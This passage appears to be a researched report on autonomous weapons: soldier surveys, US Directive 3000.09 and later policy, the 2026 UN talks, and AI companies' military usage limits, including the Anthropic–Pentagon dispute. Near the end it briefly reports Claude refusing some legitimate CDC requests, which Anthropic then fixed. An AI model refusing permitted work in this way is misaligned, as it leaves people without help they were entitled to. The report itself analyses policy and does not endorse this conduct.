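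The last robot is also far more capable than a weapon needs to be to count as autonomous. A loitering munition that searches one area for radars, for example, doesn't set its own tasks or learn from its mistakes. The robot that used force in predefined areas is closer to weapons that armies already have, even though Galliott and Wyatt class it as semi-autonomous. If that robot counts as autonomous, a slim majority of the trainees were willing to serve beside autonomous weapons.

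The trainees' main concerns were practical. About 86% rated targeting accuracy as an important risk, 83% safety and 75.5% loss of human control, but only 59% accountability. More than 80% considered it important that the robots could reduce harm to Australian forces, allies and civilians, while fewer than 12% thought the same about reducing harm to enemy combatants. The argument that a machine violates the dignity of the soldier it kills would probably have persuaded few of them.

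### Finnish officers want AI in more than routine work

Finland has a long border with Russia, which gives its officers reason to worry about falling behind. Turunen and Keinonen surveyed 134 officers on the Finnish general staff course in 2023 and 2025 for *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*. Most had served ten to fifteen years, and 69% of those invited took part.

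Asked whether AI should be limited to routine data collection and monitoring, several officers in the survey replied that such a limit would deliberately weaken their own forces. By autumn 2025 most officers wanted to use AI as widely as possible, often because they expected adversaries to do the same. They were told to assume that the uses were legal and that other NATO members had approved similar ones, which removed two common reasons to object.

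The officers still wanted people to make decisions about lethal force. Turunen and Keinonen summarise this as a demand for a human on the loop, but in many of the comments they describe, officers wanted a person to have the last word, which is closer to a human in the loop. The survey therefore doesn't show whether these officers would accept a weapon that fires unless someone stops it.

Some suggested that AI might give orders to autonomous systems but not to people. That would rule out the machine-directed patrols that fall under Lushenko's "minotaur warfare", but might let one machine send another to attack. So an officer can insist that humans lead soldiers without requiring a human to approve every shot.

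Foreign competition seems to affect acceptance more than trust. The Finnish officers cited Russia as a reason to use AI, but in Lushenko's second experiment, whether rivals, allies or partners also had the technology made no difference to trust. These findings are consistent, because an enemy's drone gives an officer a reason to want one without making the officer's own drone more reliable.

### Are soldiers more opposed than civilians?

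Carpenter's 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans, which she reported in Good Authority, suggested that service members, veterans and their families opposed autonomous weapons even more than civilians did. Families of people on active duty were more supportive than the service members themselves. Active-duty respondents didn't share supporters' hope that the weapons would save American troops.

The finding reverses the usual assumption, but it rests on very few people. Fewer than 1% of American adults are on active duty, so a representative sample of 1,000 would include fewer than ten. Veterans are far more numerous and make the broader comparison somewhat stronger, but a veteran who left the forces decades ago may know little more about autonomous weapons than a civilian does.

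Later studies neither confirm nor refute it, because none asked large groups of both soldiers and civilians Carpenter's question. The Australian results are some evidence against it. In the 2018 Ipsos poll, 59% of Australians opposed autonomous weapons, while about 47% of the trainees were unwilling to serve beside the most independent robot. Research in Estonia's *Most people yet to accept driverless military robots, study shows* (2022) reports that most civilians in an Estonian-led study would accept self-driving military vehicles only under constant human control. About half of the Australian trainees were willing to serve beside robots with more independence than that.

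Opposing a weapon is different from refusing to deploy with it, though, and trainees aged 18 to 24 don't represent experienced soldiers. The safest conclusion is that military service doesn't reliably make people more favourable to autonomous weapons. It may make them less favourable, but nobody has yet shown this with an adequate sample.

### What researchers and soldiers know and risk

AI researchers know how a system can perform well in tests and fail in conditions its makers didn't foresee. In the 2019 survey, 68% wanted AI safety, which included making systems robust, to have higher priority. Knowing how systems fail could lead researchers to conditional opposition, but they can't learn from this how soldiers will supervise a weapon or what soldiers would use without it.

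Officers know more about how human soldiers choose targets. They have seen tired people do it with poor information, so they can compare a machine with real soldiers instead of ideal ones. They must also weigh risks to their own troops against risks to civilians, a trade-off many civilians have never had to consider. One officer in Lushenko's study would accept civilian casualties if a system saved at least as many American soldiers.

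The closer people are to the fighting, the more they may want a person in control. In 2017, Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald found that soldiers preferred crewed aircraft to drones when ground troops were under fire. Drone operators disputed the findings. Both groups had relevant experience, but they face very different risks if the aircraft misses, because the soldiers are on the ground waiting for help and the operators are far away.

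Officers also risk being blamed when something goes wrong. In Lushenko's second experiment, international rules raised trust in the systems by 0.09 compared with no rules, and American rules raised it almost as much. Officers who favoured congressional approval also trusted the systems more, though this evidence was weaker. They may have thought that oversight would protect civilians, but Lushenko points out that political approval could also shield commanders from blame.

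A researcher who refuses military work risks losing a job or missing a promotion, but can often find other work in the field. Military AI may also put research itself at risk. Lushenko and researchers at Harvard wrote a position paper on this, *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025). Researchers and officers can therefore favour the same rules even if they disagree about the weapons.

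### Why the answers may not predict use in the field

A defence ministry can't predict from an officer's survey answer how a unit will use a system. Senior officers influence which technologies the forces develop and how they train people to use them, but their superiors may order them to adopt a system. In that case, opposition in a survey has little effect on whether the equipment arrives.

Galliott and Wyatt argue that if a platoon's lieutenant distrusts a robot, the soldiers probably will too, and may "ignore, minimize, or leave behind" the machine regardless of the manual. Others may use it but interrupt it so often that it saves no time. An army could therefore buy many autonomous systems that rarely operate autonomously.

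Soldiers can also make the opposite mistake and rely on a system too much. Defense One (2026) describes a West Point study of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. The researchers suspected that the pressure of battle would make people more likely to trust faulty recommendations. An officer who says in a survey that humans must decide may behave differently with thirty seconds to approve a strike.

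Samotin (2026), writing about the same research, notes that evidence on how militaries actually interact with AI is still limited. The study used a survey experiment to compare 236 West Point cadets with demographically similar civilians. This method comes closer to behaviour than an opinion poll, but it can't reproduce fear or lack of sleep. A better test would record how often soldiers overrule the software during exercises, and how often they are right to do so.

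## What do government rules require at each stage?

Many of the officers in these surveys wanted a person to make the final decision before a weapon kills. American rules don't guarantee this, because they require weapons to allow for human judgement, which a commander may exercise long before the weapon fires. The rules are less specific about the earlier stages of an attack.

| Stage | Main American rules | What people must do |
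|---|---|---|
| Production | Legal review of the weapon, and rules on procurement, quality, safety and exports | Review the weapon and accept the finished goods. No rule appears to require anyone to oversee an AI-run line. |
| Target identification and attack recommendation | The laws of war, the Pentagon's AI principles and its targeting doctrine | Use "judgment and care", with no set form of approval |
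| Engagement | Directive 3000.09 and the laws of war | Be able to exercise "appropriate" judgement, but not necessarily over each shot |

### What Directive 3000.09 requires before a weapon can fire

The main American rule on firing is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. Its best-known requirement is that weapons be designed to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

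The directive doesn't define "appropriate". The Pentagon kept the wording from the 2012 version, and Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) called this a missed opportunity to clear up an ambiguity. The directive requires weapons to be designed so that people can exercise judgement, but it doesn't specify what they must do each time a weapon is used. An officer who studies an area, chooses a type of target and launches a drone to search for it may have exercised enough judgement, even if nobody sees the vehicle before the drone hits it.

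Other parts of the directive are more concrete:

- Testing must show that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it.
- The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. Otherwise it must stop or get further input from an operator.
- Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and switch its functions on and off.

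A drone that searches one stretch of road for twenty minutes could meet all these requirements without anyone approving the strike.

Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the forces field it. Two of them are the same at both stages: the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The third is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. They check that the weapon allows for human judgement, that its design accounts for risks to people and things that aren't targets, and that lawyers have reviewed it. A substantial change to its software, mission or intended targets requires a new review.

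Formal development begins fairly late. In smaller programmes it starts after the preliminary design review, so engineers can do research and build early prototypes before any of these officials has to agree.

The directive exempts four groups of weapons from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only what an operator has selected, as long as they have no autonomous mode
- supervised weapons that protect bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, from sudden or massed attacks, if they fire only at objects
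- supervised weapons that protect deployed drones and other uncrewed craft, again only against objects
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, which could include some jammers.

The directive therefore always requires senior review of an autonomous weapon that selects people as targets, but doesn't ban it. The defence system in the nine-country survey, which destroyed "enemy units", would need a review if those units included soldiers. A supervised gun that protects a ship from missiles would not need one.

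Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous or autonomous can depend on how an officer words an order. Naming a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as selecting a target, but naming a particular model of tank doesn't. The classification can also depend on policy, because the directive defines it partly by how the Pentagon intends a weapon to operate. Tan points out that some weapons in service could act autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because policy restricts their use. Commanders need specific approval to lift such a restriction, but they may not need new hardware.

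The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need. As the directive is worded, the waiver doesn't cover the requirement that the design allow for human judgement.

Outsiders can't easily tell how strict the reviews are. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that no weapon had needed one by March 2019 and that the Pentagon declined to discuss later cases. The lack of reviews up to then could mean that the process discouraged programmes from building autonomous weapons, or that programmes designed their weapons to fit the exemptions.

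### Has the Pentagon revised the directive?

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the defence secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by September 3. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which contains the order, also requires the department to review the directive every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest public version, though the Pentagon could have issued an update without releasing it.

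The memorandum's main aim is to speed up the adoption of AI. It tells the armed forces and intelligence agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers" to AI and to give their staff the most advanced models without delay. It replaces the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on the same subject. After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, it requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or block an AI system that troops depend on.

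The public text doesn't call for human judgement over the use of force, and it mentions human oversight only in accusing America's competitors of neglecting it. Its accountability section makes commanders answerable for breaches of civil liberties, such as censorship and unlawful surveillance, but doesn't mention wrongful killings. A classified annex may contain more on these subjects.

The memorandum requires AI systems to be reliable and "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and correct it as needed. A drone would meet that definition if an operator watched it and could abort its strike, and arguably also if a team reviewed its strikes the next day and adjusted the software.

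Arizona senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the order to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if its policy update shortened testing or limited operators' ability to exercise judgement. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes his warning that weaker safeguards risked "friendly fire and civilian harm". The privacy group EPIC covered the order under the title *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

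These critics were reacting to what an update might contain. The memorandum doesn't tell the Pentagon to drop the human-judgement requirement, and it calls for rigorous testing. It also argues that AI can make operations more precise and so spare civilians, the reason that persuaded most participants in the 2022 drone experiment. But the requirement is departmental policy, so the Pentagon could weaken it without asking Congress.

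### What the Senate committee proposed

Congress could prevent that by putting the rules into law. On June 10 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill that would do so, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would turn the directive's review process into a legal requirement and spell out some of what human judgement involves:

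- Operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene or end its attack, and take manual control if it fails.
- The system must keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.
- The Pentagon must keep a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.
- Nobody may use AI for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The nuclear ban doesn't extend to choosing nuclear targets, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would prohibit.

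Most of this text came from a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The bill also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous technology and would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems. The Pentagon is already setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, due to reach initial capability by October 1, 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

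The committee's text still wouldn't require an operator to approve each use of lethal force, the rule that about 73% of Americans supported in the Americans for Responsible Innovation poll. The text would change little if "supervision" required only a working abort button at launch. If it meant that an operator had to be able to intervene throughout an attack, a drone that lost its radio link would have to break off its attack, even though much of the military case for autonomy is that drones can carry on when the enemy jams them.

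Enforcement is another weak point. The bill gives the Pentagon's operational testing office the job of checking that weapons work as expected, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

A committee draft has no legal force. Both houses of Congress must agree on a final defence bill, and it is unclear whether negotiators have kept the autonomous-weapons provisions.

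### What binds software that finds targets?

Directive 3000.09 covers a missile's own target-recognition software because it is part of a weapon. The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", which probably leaves out a program that compiles a target list on an officer's screen. *Defining Autonomy*, from the American think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that the government should treat the whole chain of software leading to a strike as a weapon system, and that this would require a new definition.

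Until then, a drone that independently picks out one truck may need approval from senior officials twice, while software that proposes a thousand targets may not need it. The difference makes sense only if the people who approve those targets examine them properly, which the directive can't ensure.

The laws of war still require commanders to attack only lawful targets and take precautions to spare civilians, whatever software they use. The Pentagon's 2020 AI principles require staff to use "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and to understand how their systems work. They also call for the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. But they don't specify how long an analyst should spend on each target, or whether anyone must check what the software discarded.

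Officials told the Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, that some Pentagon AI projects didn't keep closely to the department's guidelines. The projects it surveyed included work on target recognition. Eisner (2026) describes the watchdog's October report in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*.

The Pentagon's targeting doctrine sets out how commanders and staff choose targets. Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that the Pentagon had revised it in anticipation of a larger role for AI, according to Life.ru's *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026). According to Sputnik's account of the report, *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), people still initiate actions under the current rules, but the doctrine raises the possibility of AI systems initiating them under human control. Both outlets are Russian,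 and Sputnik is state-owned, so the exact wording is uncertain.

More rules may be coming. The June memorandum ordered a policy on AI in all national security systems within 90 days and common testing methods within 120. The policy could cover decision-support software directly without requiring a person to approve each target.

### Does any rule require people to oversee an AI-run factory?

Several sets of rules apply to a weapons factory, but none appears to require human judgement over decisions that AI makes on the production line. The rules cover what the factory makes, whether the products work, where they go and whether workers are safe.

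**Legal review.** Before the Pentagon buys or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, its lawyers must check that the weapon is consistent with domestic and international law. Many other countries have a similar duty for all new weapons under Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not joined that protocol. The lawyers ask whether an army could use the weapon lawfully, so their answer for an ordinary artillery shell doesn't depend on whether a person or a robot assembled it.

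Legal review matters more if AI designs the weapon or writes its software. Lawyers would then assess what the AI produced, such as a program for recognising tanks, but not necessarily how the AI produced it. AI that quickly produces dozens of new designs could also strain a review process built for slower changes. Under the directive, a new version of an autonomous weapon needs another senior review only if it differs substantially from the approved one, so somebody has to judge how much each change matters.

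**Procurement and quality.** Federal procurement rules make a government contracting officer, or an office acting for one, responsible for accepting the goods. The officer is not necessarily present during production and may rely on the manufacturer's inspection records. If software both scans the parts and compiles those records, the officer's acceptance may involve little more than a signature.

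**Safety.** A basic American rule for handling explosives is to expose the fewest possible people to the least possible explosive for the shortest possible time. On a munitions line, this gives managers a reason to replace workers with robots. The rule for firing, by contrast, is meant to keep people involved.

**Exports.** American companies generally need government permission to sell weapons abroad or share technical data about them with foreigners. A container factory in Kuwait might need approval if local staff could see its design files. Foreign sales of autonomous weapons also go through existing reviews, but Human Rights Watch objected that the United States would lose exclusive control of exported weapons.

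The directive's list of possible causes of battlefield failures includes some that can arise in production, such as coding errors and enemy infiltration of the industrial supply chain. The directive addresses these through weapon testing, so it covers a flaw introduced by an AI-run production line only when the flaw affects the weapon.

This arrangement is reasonable for a shell that inspectors can test in samples, but weaker when a factory keeps changing its product, because earlier tests may not apply to the current batch. A production rule could require an engineer to approve such changes without requiring anyone to watch each weld.

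### How the UN talks ended

American rules bind only American forces. Countries are negotiating a common standard under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. The members' conference in Geneva ended on November 21, 2026, with a decision to "elaborate" an agreement on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on a binding set of rules, and a majority backed them early in the week. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording then changed:

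| When | Proposed task |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| About 2:00 on Saturday morning | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

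Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, and relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors about Russia's instructions. But the legal news site Jurist also reports that states put off deciding whether the result would be binding. A group of government experts will draft the text in 2027 and 2028 and recommend what legal form it should take.

The mandate covers only lethal autonomous weapons. It does not cover target-identification software that leaves the choice to an officer, or automated factories that make ordinary shells. Even a strong treaty under this mandate would therefore not cover most of the earlier stages.

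Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons. It also cited a 2024 paper in which it had said the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The United States preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions. In its June memorandum, it accused competitors of developing autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. That belief likely explains its preference, since a government that holds it will expect a treaty to restrain its own forces more than its rivals'.

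Supporters of a treaty replied that governments didn't write the laws of war with automated targeting in mind. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, though being open to talks is a weaker commitment than supporting a ban. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate and repeated its call for binding rules.

The drone attack on Zaporizhzhia shows where the two sides differ. If treating every fuel canister as a target was a war crime, as Moffett thinks it probably was, existing law already covered that choice but was not enforced. But it is unclear under existing law whether an army may send out a weapon that nobody can call back. A treaty could settle that question, though only for the states that joined.

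Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement", according to ABC News, but accepted that people could focus on what it lacked. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, complained that states had agreed to "just talk about the issue" for another year.

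The new mandate lets the talks continue but doesn't remove the veto that weakened it. Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. Governments did that for landmines in 1997, when they negotiated a ban outside the convention. The United States, Russia and China never joined it, so a treaty negotiated this way can be stronger but may not bind the most powerful militaries.

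States have discussed other military uses of AI separately, at the UN General Assembly and at summits on responsible military AI, and the rules they have agreed there are even weaker. The United States supported a General Assembly resolution on military AI in 2024. In 2025 it voted against a similar one, which only arranged further discussion, as did Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, American diplomats objected that the 2025 resolution could lead towards a system of global governance.

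### Britain and China

British policy leaves commanders about as much flexibility as American policy does, and neither country's wording requires a person to approve every shot. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, quotes a November 2024 Ministry of Defence publication that calls for "appropriate human oversight". An earlier British policy paper promises meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". Both phrases leave open what counts as appropriate, much as the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment" does, although the promise of meaningful human control sounds stricter.

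Britain has been more willing to sign international statements. At a summit in February 2026, 35 of 85 countries, including Britain, signed a declaration on responsible military AI, while the United States and China declined, according to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit*. Signing committed Britain to shared principles but placed no new legal limits on its weapons.

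In 2018 China's diplomats told the Geneva talks that China wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but its position paper that year described such weapons so narrowly that hardly any would qualify. Among other things, the weapon had to be impossible to stop once started, and it had to kill regardless of conditions or targets. A drone with a working off switch would fall outside that description, even if it chose every target itself. The proposed ban also covered use but not development, so China could have kept developing and producing the weapons.

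## What limits do AI companies set, and have they held?

British and American rules leave commanders to judge how much human control a weapon needs. A company that supplies the software can set a stricter limit in its contract. Anthropic did this with the Pentagon, and in early 2026 the two had a dispute over whether a supplier should be able to set such limits.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

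American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive lists intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the uses.

Anthropic's terms always barred the Pentagon from using its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

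Anthropic had a different reason for each refusal. Amodei called mass surveillance incompatible with democratic values, even where it is still legal because the law hasn't caught up with AI. Anthropic objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because, in its view, today's models make too many mistakes and lack the judgement of trained troops. Amodei wrote that partly autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine are vital and that fully autonomous ones "may prove critical" to national defence. Anthropic offered to help the Pentagon make fully autonomous weapons more reliable, but Amodei said the Pentagon hadn't accepted.

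Anthropic's opposition to fully autonomous weapons is conditional, since a good enough model would remove the objection. It is also narrow, because Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that take people out of the loop entirely. Anthropic might therefore accept a drone that hunts for targets under an operator's supervision.

### What the Pentagon wanted

On February 26 the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied any interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, DW reported. If that was true, Anthropic's limits would have ruled out little that the Pentagon wanted to do at the time. The Pentagon objected to giving a supplier any say. S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon* reports the Pentagon's position that a private company can't dictate how the military uses its tools in a national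 security emergency.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Such a call would be useless to a base with missiles a minute away. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the case in California, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions.

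The January 3 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, added to the distrust. According to press reports cited in the litigation, Anthropic had raised concerns about Claude's role in the raid with Palantir, a defence software company. Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the raid.

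On February 24 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would either label it a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of military work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that one threat treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. He refused on February 26.

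### From the ultimatum to the courts

The penalties went well beyond cancelling a contract:

- **February 27:** President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.
- **March 3:** Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The next day Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.
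- **March 26:** Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures. She wrote that if the chain of command was the concern, the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude", as quoted in Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026).
- **April 8:** The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the designation under the broader of the two laws. It was reluctant to manage the Pentagon's AI purchases during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.
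- **August 27:** Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.
- **September 25:** The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the broader law by two votes to one.
- **October 13:** Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case.

The two courts reached different results partly because they applied different laws. Lin applied a law about the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. She found no real evidence of such a risk and concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public.

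In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. The court applied a 2018 law that covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product to deny its use. The majority read the law to mean that a supplier can be a risk without any bad motive.

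Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Because the law lists "manipulate" alongside "sabotage", she took "manipulate" to mean deliberate subversion, whereas Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly faults the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

Neither court ruled on whether AI should fire weapons. The September ruling left the broader designation in force, and by November 20 the full D.C. Circuit had apparently not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026) predicted that day that it probably would, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* Even if Anthropic wins completely, the Pentagon won't have to buy Claude, because Lin accepted that it may choose its own supplier.

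### What companies allow at each stage

AI companies publish usage policies for ordinary customers and sign separate agreements with defence ministries, so a company can ban a use for the public but allow it for an army. Anthropic's public policy, revised in 2025, bars customers from producing, modifying or designing weapons. OpenAI's 2025 policy bars developing, procuring or using weapons.

Google promised in 2018 not to design AI for weapons, after its employees protested against Project Maven, but it dropped the promise in February 2025. That July, the Pentagon signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, each worth up to $200 million. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses including "warfighting", automated decision-making and logistics.

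Anduril builds drones and other weapons, so it has no reason to forbid weapons design. Its limits come mainly from the law and its customers' rules. The table compares the four companies' known terms for the Pentagon.

| Company | Weapons design and production | Target identification | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (terms offered in February 2026) | Not among the two refused uses | Not among the two refused uses | No fully autonomous weapons |
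| OpenAI (agreement of February 2026) | Any lawful purpose | Any lawful purpose, but a person must make high-stakes decisions where the rules require human approval | Must not independently direct autonomous weapons where the rules require human control |
| Google (contract of July 2025) | Prototypes to improve "military advantage"; detailed limits unclear | Prototypes for intelligence and decision-making; detailed limits unclear | Detailed limits unclear |
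| Anduril | Its main business | Allowed within the law and customers' rules | Allowed within the law and customers' rules |

The Intercept, which published Biddle's report, obtained OpenAI's contract for classified networks but was still waiting for the other companies' contracts in September 2026. In a January memorandum, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services, so Google would have had to accept that wording in any later agreement.

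OpenAI presents its limit on autonomous weapons as stricter than its contract wording suggests. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets a red line against using OpenAI's technology to direct autonomous weapons, but the contract language it quotes forbids this only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Department's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, doesn't require a person to approve each shot, so the clause may forbid very little.

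OpenAI also says the contract holds the Pentagon to the rules in force at signing, even if the government later loosens them. The published sentence on testing cites the January 2023 directive by date, but the one on human control doesn't. The difference could be important because Trump has since ordered the Pentagon to update the directive.

As a practical safeguard, OpenAI also provides its models only through the cloud, arguing that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself. This makes sense for a drone that has lost its radio link, but a drone with a working link could receive its targets from a model on a distant server. The contract and OpenAI's own checks would still have to prevent that use.

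### Is production the uncontroversial stage?

Weapons design is among the most tightly restricted uses of AI for ordinary customers. Anthropic and OpenAI ban it for anyone with an account, and a company often can't tell a curious student from someone planning an attack. Once a user has a workable design, the company can't take it back. The ban may also cover a legitimate arms manufacturer unless it has a separate agreement.

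The case for waiving the ban for a state is that it can lawfully make most weapons, and its arms programmes go through legal review, procurement checks and export controls. A company also knows which ministry it is dealing with. These reasons are weaker if the government doesn't follow its own rules.

Anthropic has loosened its terms for governments over time. When it began granting exceptions in 2024, it allowed foreign intelligence analysis but kept its ban on designing or using weapons. By January 2026, its terms for the Pentagon also allowed offensive cyber operations. In the negotiations it refused only two uses, and weapons design wasn't one of them. Anthropic therefore seems to have been ready to let the Pentagon design conventional weapons with Claude, and the two sides didn't argue about it in public.

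Anthropic's limits depend as much on the customer as on the stage, whether production, targeting or firing. A private person may not use Claude to design a rifle, but under the terms Anthropic offered, the Pentagon could apparently have used it to design a missile. It could also have used Claude to analyse intelligence on possible targets, but not to run a weapon that selected and attacked them with no person involved.

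The D.C. Circuit noted that Anthropic has trained Claude to refuse to help make biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons. Treaties ban biological and chemical weapons for states too, so a government can't seek an exception by arguing that its work on them is lawful. The United States could make that argument for nuclear weapons, which it lawfully makes and maintains. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the American stockpile, was funding work that used Claude until the agency ordered a pause in March 2026. Lin's order doesn't describe that work, so it may not have involved warheads.

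None of these companies is known to have a specific rule on AI running a weapons factory. Anthropic's public ban on producing weapons seems to bar ordinary customers from this. OpenAI's agreement lets the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose, which could include scheduling work at a munitions plant. The lack of a dispute over this use is only weak evidence of acceptance, since the Pentagon may never have asked to use AI this way.

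### How would a company know that its limit had been broken?

If a customer breaks a contractual limit, the supplier can end the contract or sue. But it must first find out, which is difficult on a classified network.

Lin found that Anthropic's limit was "purely contractual". The company couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model it had already delivered. A program on the government version gave each request a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores and the program couldn't block anything. If the Pentagon had used Claude in a fully autonomous weapon, Anthropic might have learned of it only from a contractor, a whistleblower or the press. Anthropic had few ways to find out how the military was using its model. One was to ask Palantir, and when it asked about the Venezuela operation, the Pentagon cited the question as a reason to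 distrust the company.

A company can also train a model to refuse certain requests, a limit that doesn't depend on the customer's honesty. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's requests, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

The D.C. Circuit majority took this kind of control seriously. The Pentagon will keep needing newer models, and each could come with new refusals. The best counterargument is that the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test every version before they use it. Testing should catch a model that refuses to discuss air strikes at all, but it could more easily miss a refusal that appears only in an unusual operation, when an officer would have the least time to find another model.

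OpenAI kept more ways to check that its limits are followed. It runs its own safety software, including classifiers (programs that flag forbidden uses), and has engineers and researchers with security clearances working on the project. The company says these measures will let it independently verify that nobody crosses its red lines. If they work as described, they are a clear improvement on a limit that nobody at the company can check.

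OpenAI's arrangement with the Pentagon still has gaps. A classifier may detect a request to rank a list of vehicles but not whether an officer examines the list or passes it straight to a drone. Secrecy rules could also stop cleared employees from telling the public about a violation. OpenAI could respond to a violation by terminating the contract, but after what happened to Anthropic, OpenAI's managers would have to consider whether the Pentagon might retaliate.

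### What happens when a rival accepts

OpenAI reached its agreement on February 27, the day Trump and Hegseth announced the ban on Anthropic. OpenAI said it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company, and it opposed labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk.

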